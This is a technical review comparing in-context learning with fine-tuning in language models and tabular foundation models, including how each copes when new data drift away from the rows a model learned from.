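A model pretrained on ever-new synthetic tables has nothing to memorise, so memorisation should not weaken its ability to learn from context rows. Fine-tuning on a single table could weaken that ability, because the rule for the labels is the same at every step and the model can store it in its weights. Rubachev and colleagues found that TabPFN v2's attention to the context rows became more informative after fine-tuning, which is reassuring, at least for short runs.

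### The first comparisons

Early comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models often changed other things too. In 2022, Liu, Tam and colleagues fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, by training only multipliers on its internal activations, much as DiagScale does in TabPFN-3. The fine-tuned model reached 72.4% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 66.6% for GPT-3 with examples in its context. GPT-3 was 16 times larger, but T0 had already been trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, so the result does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

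In 2023, Mosbach and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using the same models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples for both methods. On data from other sources, the fine-tuned models did at least as well as those that only saw the examples in context, though the results varied a lot between runs.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies that favour context have the opposite weakness, poor fine-tuning, which in one case consisted of a single pass through the data. The studies of tabular models disagreed for similar reasons.

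### Facts that a model can use in only one direction

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning, and tested what it could infer. They used fictional people and invented words so that the model could not already know the answers.

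One dataset describes fictional celebrities. If a sentence says that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, a reader can also answer the question of who directed it. Fine-tuning on text that puts the name $A$ before the description $B$ raises $p(B \mid A)$, but the question depends on $p(A \mid B)$. In a consistent probability distribution, the two are linked by Bayes' rule:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

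Training does not force the model's answers to reflect this link. But when the sentence is in the context, the model can find the description there and copy the name next to it.

| Test | After fine-tuning | With the data in context |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's name from the description | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| Reversed comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | Lower | Somewhat better |
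| Syllogisms with invented words | Above chance | Much better |
| Reversals and syllogisms in a large invented hierarchy | Above chance on reversals | Better |
| Categories known from a single fact | Low | Hardly better |

The near-zero score understates how much the tuned model learned. The test offered one right name and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The tuned model scored lower because it always favoured names that had come after a description in training, and the right names never had.

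The hierarchy is based on real animals and objects, with invented words for everything. A typical inference is that if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, possibly because other facts in the 2,200 documents supported the same conclusion. Putting documents in context still worked better on most tests, even though the context held only about an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets. Lampinen and colleagues shortened the input because long contexts caused interference.

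The proposed remedy is to have the model make inferences from context first and then train on them. With one prompt, the model rephrases and reverses each sentence. With another, it has the whole dataset in its context and connects one document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original and generated text together brought the score on the celebrity test close to that of in-context learning, and on the hierarchy it often did better. The model then no longer needs the documents at prediction time. But generating the extra text takes compute in advance, and the text helps mainly with the kinds of inference the prompts cover.

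Tables avoid part of this problem because the user specifies which column to predict. A user who has been predicting repayment from income with a frozen tabular model can predict income from repayment by passing the same rows with income as the label. Fine-tuning a model to predict repayment doesn't directly train it to predict income.

### Patterns that take many examples

Ghosh and colleagues tested a different kind of learning, using strings of symbols that follow a grammar. In one of their grammars, a block can be "3 1" or "1 2 3", and it combines with other blocks in a limited number of orders. The strings have no meaning, so the model can only learn the pattern. They tested 18 open language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and used the same strings, up to 1,024 of them, for in-context learning and fine-tuning.

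A model's loss on a valid string depends on its weights and on what precedes the string. Both differ between fine-tuning and in-context adaptation, so the researchers needed a score that would be fair to each method. They compared the loss on valid strings with the loss on strings that break the grammar, often by only a few symbols. The score is an AUC, the probability that a valid string has a lower loss than an invalid one. This difficulty hardly arises on tables, because both methods have the same label to predict.

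Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same grammar, although a few models did almost as well with in-context learning. When the test strings came from a different grammar, both methods did equally well, and they worked only if that grammar was close to the training one. Larger models were better at learning from context, but size made no difference to fine-tuning. In-context learning also depended on which symbols the grammar used, even though the choice of symbols should not matter.

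These results are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues because the tasks and models differ. To learn a grammar, a model must extract regularities from hundreds of strings, which fine-tuning went over up to 50 times, whereas to reverse a fact it needs only to find one sentence and use it differently. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a commercial model built to handle long inputs, while many of the open models were small and old. Neither study tested a leading model of late 2026, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

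A tabular model's task is closer to learning a grammar, since it must infer a rule from many noisy rows. Yet frozen tabular models do this well, and fine-tuning improves the newest ones only a little. This is probably because they were trained on this kind of inference across millions of tables, while language models get much less direct training in it.

### Memories outside the weights

Language models can also consult stored text that is too long for their context. In 2020, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues published *Generalization through Memorization*, which adds a nearest-neighbour search to a trained language model. The system goes through a text and stores a pair for every position: the model's internal vector $k_i$ for the preceding words, and the word $w_i$ that came next. To predict a new word, it computes the vector $q$ for the current text, finds the nearest stored vectors and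 weights their words by distance:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(w) \propto \sum_{i:\, w_i = w} \exp(-\|q - k_i\|^2).$$

This is the same kind of weighted average as in the earlier example with three rows, with words in place of numbers. The final prediction mixes it with the model's own:

$$p(w) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(w) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(w).$$

If the neighbours give a word a probability of 0.8, the model gives it 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the result is 0.35.

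Khandelwal and colleagues compared storing text with training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per token, where lower is better) of 13.7 when it could search a store of 3 billion tokens. The same architecture trained on those 3 billion tokens, without a store, reached 15.2. So keeping examples outside the weights can work better than training on them, although the store takes up far more space than the weights and every prediction requires a search.

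Retrieval-augmented generation puts retrieved text into the model's input. The original experiments tested this on 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. The system named about 70% of a given year's holders correctly when it retrieved from that year's Wikipedia, and at most 12% when it retrieved from the other year's. The weights were the same in every case, so the difference came from the stored text.

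Both systems fit the description of non-parametric memory better than a tabular foundation model does, because their stored entries do not change one another. The tasks also differ, since a passage about a president usually contains the answer, while no single past loan determines whether the next one will be repaid.

### Training on the examples in the context

In test-time training, a language model takes gradient steps on the examples it has just received. Akyürek and colleagues tested this in 2024 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with a model of 8 billion parameters and ten examples per task. To make each training task, they held out one example and used the others as context. They trained LoRA weights to predict the held-out answer, then gave the tuned model all ten examples with the new question.

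Accuracy rose from 50.5% with the ten examples only in context to 57.8% when the model was also trained on them. The examples evidently contained information that the frozen model could not extract from its context. The tuned model still had the examples in context, so the result supports combining training with context but does not show that training can replace it.

This is essentially the method for fine-tuning a tabular foundation model. The gain is much larger than is typical for newer tabular models, perhaps because general language models have more room to improve at learning from examples. With only ten examples, the computing time is also modest, but each new task needs its own training run.

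### Whole tables as text

A general language model can read a table as text and easily copy values from it. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested whether one can also predict the labels of new rows. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 all the labelled rows and test rows in one message, with no tools or fine-tuning, and compared it with eight standard classifiers, including nearest neighbours, logistic regression and boosted trees. Garnelo works for Fundamental, which develops tabular models.

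The researchers first checked whether Claude already knew the datasets. They removed every row of one class from the context and asked for the labels of those rows. A method that learns only from context cannot name a class it has no examples of, so it should get every label wrong. All eight classifiers got every label wrong, but Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on two famous datasets, one on irises and one on breast cancer. Those answers could only have come from its weights. After such checks, 11 of the 19 datasets remained for the main analysis.

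Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested several common explanations for poor performance on tables:

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Move the classes apart | Small improvement, still far below the classifiers |
| Text hides the columns | Add the right answer as a column among up to 60 others | Copied almost perfectly |
| Long numbers | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
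| Too many predictions at once | Ask for half or a quarter as many | No improvement |

The researchers varied the number of columns by replacing the original ones with random weighted sums of them. As the number grew, all eight classifiers stayed level or improved, while Claude got worse. With about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

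The trend on these datasets is noisy, with a correlation of only −0.21 between the number of columns and the score. In a cleaner test, the researchers took 20 artificial tasks with two features each and spread those features over as many as 64 columns. The extra columns were mixtures of the original two, so the problem stayed the same. Claude's score still fell sharply, but the classifiers' scores did not.

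More columns also make the text longer. In the copying test, Claude could still find one column in a long table, but a prediction may require it to combine all of them. A tabular model compresses each row into a vector and can then compare two rows with a single dot product. A language model has no built-in row vector, which may be part of the problem, although Garnelo and Czarnecki do not identify the cause.

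On the two-column tasks, Claude's predictions matched those of a nearest-neighbour classifier on 91% of the test points and those of a similar distance-based method on 91.6%. The predictions of Qwen3-235B, an open model, were also closest to those of distance-based methods. This resembles the retrieval account of tabular models. On the real datasets, though, none of 252 versions of standard classifiers matched more than 64.8% of Claude's answers. Claude's explanations did little to clarify its method, because the rule it described did not match the data in 14 of the 20 two-column tasks.

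The study therefore shows that a model can retrieve an item from its context perfectly and still be unable to learn a rule from the context as a whole. It does not show that in-context learning fails with many columns, because the eight rivals included no tabular foundation models, which handle hundreds of features. The result also applies only to predictions made without tools, since a language model that can run code could train boosted trees on the table.

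### Why language models are hard to compare on tables

Other work suggests that language models are unreliable at this task. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) found in *Robustness is Important* that just renaming the variables could change a language model's prediction error by as much as 82%. A tabular model that ignores column names cannot have this weakness.

Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization*, re-tested TabuLa-8B, the language model that had beaten random guessing without any labelled rows from the new table. On 165 datasets, its typical advantage over always naming the most common class was close to zero for tasks with two classes or with ordinary categories. Both findings can be true because always naming the most common class can be harder to beat than random guessing. If 80% of loans are repaid, guessing randomly between the two classes is right 50% of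 the time, and always predicting repayment is right 80% of the time. They also found that some of the datasets with the best scores had leaked into training, in some cases completely.

Çelik and Purucker write in *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?* that no thorough benchmark yet compares language models with tabular models. They work for Prior Labs, which sells tabular models, but the obstacles they describe are real. Public tables may be in the training data, how a table is converted to text can change the result, and running the models is expensive. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that 100,000 rows with 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens and cost $80 per attempt, if a model could accept that much text. According to Çelik and Purucker, language models do well with 64 or fewer labelled rows, where knowing what the columns mean can matter more than the statistics.

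### A frozen tabular model against a tuned language model

*Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, November 2026) compared frozen TabFM with a fine-tuned open language model at predicting changes in companies' earnings for the next year. TabFM was more accurate than the language model and several tree-based models. It also needed less computation than the language model, although some of the tree-based models were faster.

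Synthetic pretraining also gives TabFM an advantage in finance. A language model's pretraining data may include text about a company's later results, which would make its forecasts of past years look better than they should. TabFM was not trained on such text.

The comparison cannot show whether in-context adaptation is better than fine-tuning, because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. A fairer test would be to fine-tune TabFM on the same earnings data and compare it with the frozen version. Huang also warns that results on one task cannot establish which kind of model is best in general.

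Bankruptcy prediction gave a different result. Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN and Llama-3.3-70B on more than a million company records from Central Europe, where bankruptcies are rare. The boosted-tree models XGBoost and CatBoost beat both at every forecasting horizon, and the language model's probabilities were unreliable. TabPFN's stated limit at the time was at most 50,000 rows, too few to fit all the records in one context. Newer versions might do better.

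Language models may be more useful for preparing a table than for predicting from it. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), a coding agent based on a language model repeatedly edits the data preparation around a frozen TabFM and tests each change by cross-validation on the training rows. The agent can use background knowledge about the columns, choose context rows for large or unbalanced tables and correct the predicted probabilities. On TabArena, Kong and colleagues report Elo ratings of 1,941 for this system and 1,769 for TabFM alone in classification, and 2,392 and 2,055 in regression. Neither model's weights change, so what the agent learns about the table is stored in the pipeline's code.

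## What happens when the new rows come from a different distribution?

Most benchmarks pick the context rows and the query rows at random from the same table. A bank, however, has last year's loans and needs predictions for next year's applicants. By then, the applicants, the economy and the bank's own rules may have changed. Any such difference between the data a model learned from and the data it predicts on is called distribution shift.

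A model that learns from its context can face two kinds of distribution shift. The bank's table may differ from the tables used in pretraining, and the bank's new applications may differ from the old loans that serve as context. Context rows help with the first shift because they come from the bank's own table, but they cause the second when they are out of date.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that pretraining draws the context and query rows of each synthetic table from the same process. Pretraining therefore does not prepare the model for query rows from a different process, unless the developers add tables with such mismatches. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) calls these mismatches the primary failure modes of in-context learners.

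### Three kinds of shift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, distinguish three kinds of shift. Covariate shift changes the distribution of the features, $p(x)$; label shift changes the class frequencies, $p(y)$; and concept shift changes the relation between features and label, $p(y \mid x)$. They add that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also calls concept shift "conditional shift", but *TAFFY* (2026) uses that term for a change in the distribution of features within each class, $p(x \mid y)$.

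Suppose the bank has 1,000 old loans, half to people with low incomes and half to people with high incomes. In the low-income group 60% repaid, and in the high-income group 90% did. Three things might then happen:

- **Covariate shift.** The bank opens branches in poorer towns, so 60% of applicants now have low incomes. People at each income level repay as often as before.
- **Label shift.** A recession doubles the default rate from 25% to 50%, but the mix of incomes among defaulters stays the same, and so does the mix among those who repay.
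- **Concept shift.** Interest rates rise, and high-income borrowers, who took out the larger loans, now repay only half the time. Nothing changes for the others.

| | Low-income share of applicants | Repayment rate, low income | Repayment rate, high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old loans | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| After covariate shift | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| After label shift | 60% | 33% | 75% |
| After concept shift | 50% | 60% | 50% |

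A model with the old loans in its context predicts 60% and 90% in every case. These predictions are still correct after the covariate shift. After the label shift, they are too high for both groups but still rank the applicants correctly. After the concept shift, both the predictions and the ranking are wrong.

The bank cannot tell from the applications alone which shift has occurred. The covariate shift and the label shift produce the same share of low-income applicants, and the concept shift leaves the applications unchanged. The bank needs new outcomes to tell, and these arrive late. The label shift caused by the recession is not extreme, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.14 from the original distribution. *TAFFY* uses a divergence of 0.1 as its example of a mild shift, which is enough to move two equal classes to about 72% and 28%.

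### What fresh rows can repair

If the bank had enough loans from the new period, it could use only those as context, and all three problems would disappear. Usually it has many old loans and few new ones, so it might add 100 new loans to the 1,000 old ones.

After the covariate shift, the old loans are still correct examples, so the bank should keep them. New loans help mainly where the old ones are sparse. If only ten old borrowers had low incomes, the estimate of their repayment rate would have a standard error of 15 percentage points.

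After the concept shift, the old loans make the estimated repayment rate less accurate. The context now holds 500 old high-income loans with a repayment rate of 90% and 50 new ones with a rate of 50%. Their average is 86%, which is about 36 points too high for new loans. With ten times as many old loans, the average would be almost 90%. The new loans alone would give an estimate of about 50%, with a standard error of only 7 points.

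After the label shift, the old loans also bias the average, but the bank can still use them. The overall odds of repayment have fallen from 3:1 to 1:1, so the bank can correct its estimates by dividing each applicant's odds by three. A 60% chance of repayment becomes 33%, and a 90% chance becomes 75%. The bank then needs the new loans only to estimate the overall default rate.

Fine-tuning on the mixed loans would have the same problem, because the single probability with the lowest log loss on those 550 high-income loans is also 86%. Dropping the old rows from the context takes no training, but the bank still has to know that they are out of date. A real tabular model could do better than a plain average if the table has a date column and the rows show that the date matters.

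### Lower accuracy does not always mean a worse model

Some shifts reduce accuracy much more than others. Nguyen and colleagues measured 14 shifts with TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, some on ordinary tables and some on images and texts that other models had converted into rows of numbers. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points on a table of adult incomes to a loss of 83.5 points on Covertype. In half of the cases, accuracy fell by less than 5 points or did not fall.

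New rows can also be harder or easier to predict. If the bank's model predicts repayment whenever the probability is above 50%, it approves everyone. It is right for 75% of the old loans and 72% of the loans after the covariate shift, although its probabilities are exactly correct both times. After the label shift it is right for only 50%, while a model with up-to-date context would reach 70%. Only that 20-point gap is a failure to adapt, and a measured drop in accuracy does not show whether the model failed to adapt or the rows became harder.

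### When the table is unlike the pretraining tables

*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for when the table at hand differs from the pretraining data. It considers regression tasks in which each label is an unknown function of $d$ features plus normal noise. The functions differ in smoothness, and smoother ones are easier to learn. Pretraining mixes several levels of smoothness. The test tasks all have one level, $\beta$, and some functions may be more common among them than they were in pretraining.

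The theorem measures this difference by the chi-squared divergence. Let $r$ be the ratio of a task's frequency at test time to its frequency in pretraining. Then

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}[r^2] - 1.$$

In the earlier example with slopes of 8 and 12, suppose every test table has a slope of 12. Then $r$ is 2 for half of the pretraining tables and 0 for the rest, so $\chi^2 = 1$. If only one pretraining table in a thousand had a slope of 12, $\chi^2$ would be 999. If the test tables had a slope of 20, which never occurred in pretraining, $\chi^2$ would be infinite.

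For any fixed limit on this divergence, a large enough transformer with enough pretraining has an average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of at most

$$C\, n^{-2\beta/(2\beta + d)}$$

with $n$ context rows, where $C$ depends neither on $n$ nor on the size of the shift. With five features, doubling the context lowers this bound by 27% for $\beta = 2$ and by 35% for $\beta = 4$. The network gets no information about $\beta$ except through the context rows. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method could improve on this rate, even one designed with full knowledge of the test tasks.

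The proof splits the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} \le 4R\sqrt{(\chi^2 + 1)\,\varepsilon} \;+\; 2 \times (\text{error of the ideal Bayesian predictor}).$$

Here $R$ is a limit on the size of the function values, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the network's pretraining loss exceeds that of the ideal Bayesian predictor. The shift affects only the first part of the bound, which shrinks as the network gets closer to the ideal. For the slope that occurs once in a thousand tables, $\varepsilon$ has to be 1,000 times smaller to give the same bound as with no shift. The second part falls at the best possible rate for every function that the prior allows, however rare.

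The theorem's assumptions are strong. Training must find the best weights for the network's size, and the theorem gives no figure for how large the network or the pretraining set must be. Ma and colleagues list four cases in which fine-tuning may still help: the network is too small, there was too little pretraining, the shift is large, or the new task lies outside what pretraining covered. A real table could fall under any of these, and nobody can compute $\chi^2$ for it. The theorem also assumes that the context and query rows come from the same task, so it does not apply when the context is stale.

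Ma and colleagues tested a 24-layer transformer on simulated tasks with 30 context rows and five features. Its errors were similar with and without a shift. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, since a model pretrained only on handwritten digits predicted house prices well in the experiments described earlier.

On unusual tables, a small model trained for the task can outperform pretrained tabular models. One example comes from biology, where cells sometimes alter letters of their RNA after copying it from DNA. In *When Simpler ICL Outperforms Pretrained Tabular Foundation Models for RNA Editing*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Eisenberg, Rahamim and colleagues predicted how much of this editing takes place in single cells from the activity of their genes. They trained a small model that computes a score from the cell's genes and then corrects it using similar labelled cells,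 with a learned gate that sets the size of the correction. The model had the best overall rank correlation and beat the pretrained tabular models on most tissues. It took about 1.4 minutes per test fold, a 45-fold speed-up.

The winning model also uses labelled rows when it predicts, so its win is not evidence against learning from context. It differs from the pretrained models in architecture, training data and size, and any of these could explain the result. Gene tables can also have thousands of columns, so the number of features may have been as much of a problem as their distribution.

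### What earlier models did under shift

Before tabular foundation models became common, Gardner and colleagues built TableShift, a benchmark of 15 two-class tasks. Each task has some test rows from the same population as the training data and some from a different one, such as a new region or type of school. The researchers tested 19 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks and techniques designed for robustness.

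Accuracy on familiar rows and accuracy on shifted rows had a correlation of 0.81. Part of this correlation comes from pooling 15 tasks, since a task that is easy in one population tends to be easy in another. Familiar accuracy and the change in class frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. The robust methods reduced the gap between familiar and shifted accuracy, but mostly by doing worse on familiar rows. No method consistently beat boosted trees.

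Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned standard models did significantly worse on data from a different distribution. The benchmark therefore can't show how common harmful shifts are, and it may slightly favour new methods over the models used to select the tasks.

### Nine frozen models on three shifts

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine frozen models on three TableShift tasks. The models were four versions of TabPFN, two versions of TabICL, and one each of Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. They gave each model the training rows as context and scored its predictions by AUC.

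| Task | What changes | Context rows | Familiar / shifted test rows | Results by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (repaying a home-equity loan) | Risk level, and with it the repayment rate | 2,220 | 278 / 6,914 | Moderate losses. TabICL and TabICLv2 did best on shifted rows. Mitra lost most. |
| Childhood Lead (high lead in the blood) | Household poverty | 11,807 | 1,476 / 11,466 | Largest losses. TabPFN v2 and TabPFN-3 did best on both sets. TabICL and TabICLv2 lost more. Mitra and LimiX were below most on shifted rows. |
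| Voting (turnout in US elections) | Southern states instead of the rest | 37,548 | 4,694 / 23,103 | Smallest losses. All but Mitra had an AUC of 0.88–0.90 on familiar rows. No results for TabFM and LimiX. |

Loza and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether every model did worse on the shifted rows. They write that every model did worse on every dataset, with losses from 0.003 to 0.060, but they also report negative losses, meaning improvements, for some models in two of their three groups. They plot the individual scores without listing them, but the group results narrow down which models improved. One of the two groups contains only Mitra, which lost the most on HELOC and Childhood Lead, so its improvement must have been on Voting. The other group consists of TabICL, TabICLv2 and LimiX, and the most likely exception there is one of the TabICL versions on HELOC or Voting.

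The test sets are also too small to show whether the smallest differences are gains or losses. With 278 familiar rows, an AUC of about 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, while the standard error for Voting is about 0.005. Repeating the run with five random seeds does not reduce this error if the test rows stay the same. The results therefore support a loss on average, and a clear loss on Childhood Lead, but not a loss for every model on every dataset.

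The choice of AUC also explains why the drop on HELOC looks smaller here than in TableShift. Gardner and colleagues found that the accuracy of the best boosted trees fell by 22.6 percentage points on HELOC, 5.1 on Childhood Lead and 2.6 on Voting. A pure label shift leaves AUC unchanged, because AUC does not depend on how common each class is. In the bank's example, AUC is 0.70 before and after the recession, while accuracy drops from 75% to 50%. Any real loss of AUC on HELOC must therefore come from something other than class frequencies. Such a loss is plausible because TableShift splits HELOC by an outside estimate of each borrower's risk, which can also change the features and their relation to the label.

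The comparison between models is even weaker, partly because two of them could not always use the full context. Mitra could take only 10,000 context rows, though two of the tasks supplied more, and LimiX had to use a sample of the context on Childhood Lead. Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real tables does not make models more robust, but they count TabFM as pretrained on real data while describing its training tables as synthetic.

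### New periods and new groups

We learn little about a frozen model from its drop in performance under shift if boosted trees drop just as much. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper behind the BeyondArena benchmark, compares the two on test rows from later periods and from unseen groups, such as new hospitals.

Frozen models trail tuned conventional models both on tables with a time split and on tables with unseen groups, but the gap on time-split tables may be due to their size. Of the tables with a time split, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and frozen models do worse on large tables anyway. In a regression that included the time split, size and other properties, only large size and unseen groups were significantly linked to a worse rank for the best frozen model.

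A shift over time seems to hurt frozen models about as much as it hurts competing models, while new groups seem to hurt frozen models more. This is possibly because rows from the same hospital resemble one another, so a model that relies on similar rows has fewer of them to use when the hospital is new. Preprocessing also matters. TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially on the grouped tables when the researchers switched off their special treatment of the group column.

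### Does a longer context help under shift?

*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) tests whether more context rows can make up for a change in distribution, such as when a bank uses old loans to make predictions about new ones. It uses eight large datasets. In seven, the test rows come from a later period, and in the eighth they come from new search queries. The researchers kept the test rows fixed and gave frozen models between 10,000 and 640,000 context rows.

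In the table below, lower is better for error and higher is better for average precision, a score for ranking rare outcomes.

| Task | Measure | Model | 10,000 rows | 80,000 rows | 640,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Error | TabPFN-3.5 | 1.583 | 1.492 | 1.421 |
| Search relevance | Error | TabPFN-3.5 | 0.159 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Bank fraud | Average precision | TabPFN-3.5 | 0.034 | 0.067 | 0.079 |
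| Cooking time | Error | Kumo-Tabular, small | 0.4855 | 0.4829 | 0.4808 |
| Cooking time | Error | Kumo-Tabular, large | 0.4850 | 0.4825 | 0.4852 |
| Jane Street (financial market) | Error | TabPFN-3 | 0.8088 | 0.8074 | 0.8061 |
| Jane Street (financial market) | Error | TabICLv2 | 0.8104 | 0.8081 | 0.8115 |
| Flight delays | Average precision | Kumo-Tabular, large | 0.3555 | 0.3627 | 0.3669 |
| Flight delays | Average precision | Kumo-Tabular, medium | 0.3582 | 0.3632 | 0.3513 |

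More context helped a great deal on weather, search relevance and fraud, but other curves flattened. TabPFN-3.5 stopped improving on Jane Street and flight delays after 320,000 rows. In three of the cases above, performance peaked at 80,000 rows and ended lower than it was at 10,000. These reversals are small, but on Jane Street and flight delays they are clearly larger than the variation between random seeds.

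The shift can't be the whole explanation, because other models kept improving on the same rows. TabICLv2's pretraining tables had at most 60,000 rows, so its reversal on Jane Street may be partly due to a context longer than any it had trained on. The published scores for these models cover only the shifted rows. Scores on rows from the same distribution as the context would help separate the two causes, since an overly long context should lower those scores too.

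Conventional models can also get worse with more data. The researchers tuned plain neural networks and decided when to stop training them using validation rows from either the training period or a later one. With later rows, performance on the shifted test set mostly improved or held steady as the training set grew. With rows from the training period, it eventually fell on the weather, flight delay and cooking time tasks, even while performance on data from that period kept rising. LightGBM was less affected. The effect appeared at around a million training rows.

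Rubachev and colleagues reduced the problem to sizes that a frozen model can handle by making the training data more outdated. To predict flight delays, for example, they kept only flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested on flights from 2024. They then supplied 5,000 to 40,000 labelled rows that resembled the test period more closely than the training data did. TabPFN-3.5 used these rows as extra context, while the neural network used them only to choose its settings and when to stop training.

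The extra rows greatly improved TabPFN-3.5 when there were few old ones. But as the number of old rows grew, its predictions for the test period got worse, as the bank's average did when old loans outnumbered new ones. The neural network was more stable and sometimes kept improving, and it gained little from a larger validation set. However, the two models used the recent rows for different purposes, and a network that relied on validation rows similar to its training rows also got worse, so these results don't show that changing weights handles shift better than using context.

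### Fine-tuning on later data

None of these studies fine-tuned the pretrained models. Rubachev and colleagues had fine-tuned TabPFN v2 in a 2025 study, and they also tested it on TabReD, a collection of industrial tables with time-ordered splits. TabPFN v2 could not take the full tables, so they drew five smaller samples from each of eight datasets and ran each sample with five random seeds.

Fine-tuned TabPFN v2 beat the frozen model on almost all of the TabReD datasets. The exception was Sberbank Housing, a table of property prices, where fine-tuning often made predictions worse. Both versions were less stable than TabM, a conventional neural network. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that models that predict from similar past rows may have difficulty with changes over time. But TabReD also has many more engineered features than the academic tables on which fine-tuned TabPFN v2 had beaten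 TabM, so change over time is not the only difference between them.

Part of the fine-tuned version's gain could also come from using more recent rows rather than from changing the weights. That version used validation rows to choose its learning rate and stopping point, and in TabReD these rows fall between the training and test periods. In the data-scaling study, this kind of signal made a large difference to neural networks.

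### Has anyone isolated the effect of the route?

To tell whether context or fine-tuning copes better with shift, a study would need the same pretrained model in both versions, and test rows with and without the shift from the same tables. No study here has both:

| Study | Same model frozen and fine-tuned | Same tables with and without shift |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg and colleagues, RNA editing | No | No |
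| Loza and colleagues, three TableShift tasks | No, frozen only | Yes |
| *Beyond IID*, 142 tables | No, frozen only | For two tables, as a side test |
| Rubachev and colleagues, data scaling | No, frozen only | For conventional models |
| Rubachev and colleagues, TabReD | Yes | No |

The closest test, on TabReD, suggests that fine-tuning usually still helps when the test rows come from a later period, at least for TabPFN v2. It can't show whether the shift makes the gain larger or smaller. The newer models gain much less from fine-tuning in general.

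Researchers could run the missing experiment by fine-tuning a current model such as TabPFN-3 on the older rows of each TabReD table, then scoring the frozen and tuned versions on both a random sample of the older period and the later period. The frozen version should get the validation rows as context, so that both versions learn from the same labels. If fine-tuning helped less on the later rows than on the older sample, it would have fitted the weights to patterns that did not last.

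## How can a model be made to cope with shifted data?

Developers can pretrain a model on synthetic tables in which the data shifts. Once the model is in use, the user can correct its predictions, add labelled rows from the new data to its context, or adjust some of its weights. A user who can do none of these can at least test whether the predictions have become unreliable.

### Pretraining on tables that drift

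In ordinary PFN pretraining, one unchanging process generates all the rows of a synthetic table. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, let the process drift instead. They build each table as follows:

1. Sample a random causal graph, as for the original TabPFN. Its edges have weights that determine how strongly one node affects another.
2. Choose a few edges that will change over time and keep the rest fixed.
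3. Sample a second random graph that takes the time as input and outputs the changes in those edge weights.
4. Generate rows for each period with that period's weights, and give each row a time stamp.
5. Use the earlier periods as context rows and the later ones as query rows.

For example, suppose the labels follow $y = 10x$ in the first period, $y = 11x$ in the second and $y = 12x$ in the third. For $x = 2$ in the fourth period, a model that averages over the earlier periods predicts 22, while one that continues the trend predicts 26. One graph produces all the changes, so they are often correlated, as they might be when a recession affects several relations at once. The features and the label are at random positions in the main graph, so the same procedure produces covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

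Helli and colleagues pretrained a TabPFN on about 31 million such tables and tested it on 18 small classification tables, eight of them synthetic, with test rows from later periods. The comparison below is with the best other method on each measure. The other methods included boosted trees and the ordinary TabPFN.

| Measure on later periods | Synthetic tables: best other | Synthetic tables: drift model | Real tables: best other | Real tables: drift model |
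|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gains were large on the synthetic tables, whose shifts are stronger and probably closer to the ones in pretraining. On the real tables, the gain in AUC was well within the margin of error, but accuracy and calibration improved. The drift model becomes less confident the further a row lies in the future, which helps calibration. On real rows from the same periods as the context, its accuracy was 81.4%, slightly below the ordinary TabPFN's 82.2%.

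The same experiments tested dropping old rows. On the synthetic tables, CatBoost's AUC rose from 0.613 to 0.684 when it trained only on the latest period, and to 0.730 when it had all periods and a time column. On the real tables, using only the latest period lowered the AUC from 0.794 to 0.752, while adding the time column made almost no difference. On real tables of this size, having fewer rows seems to hurt the model more than having fresher ones helps it.

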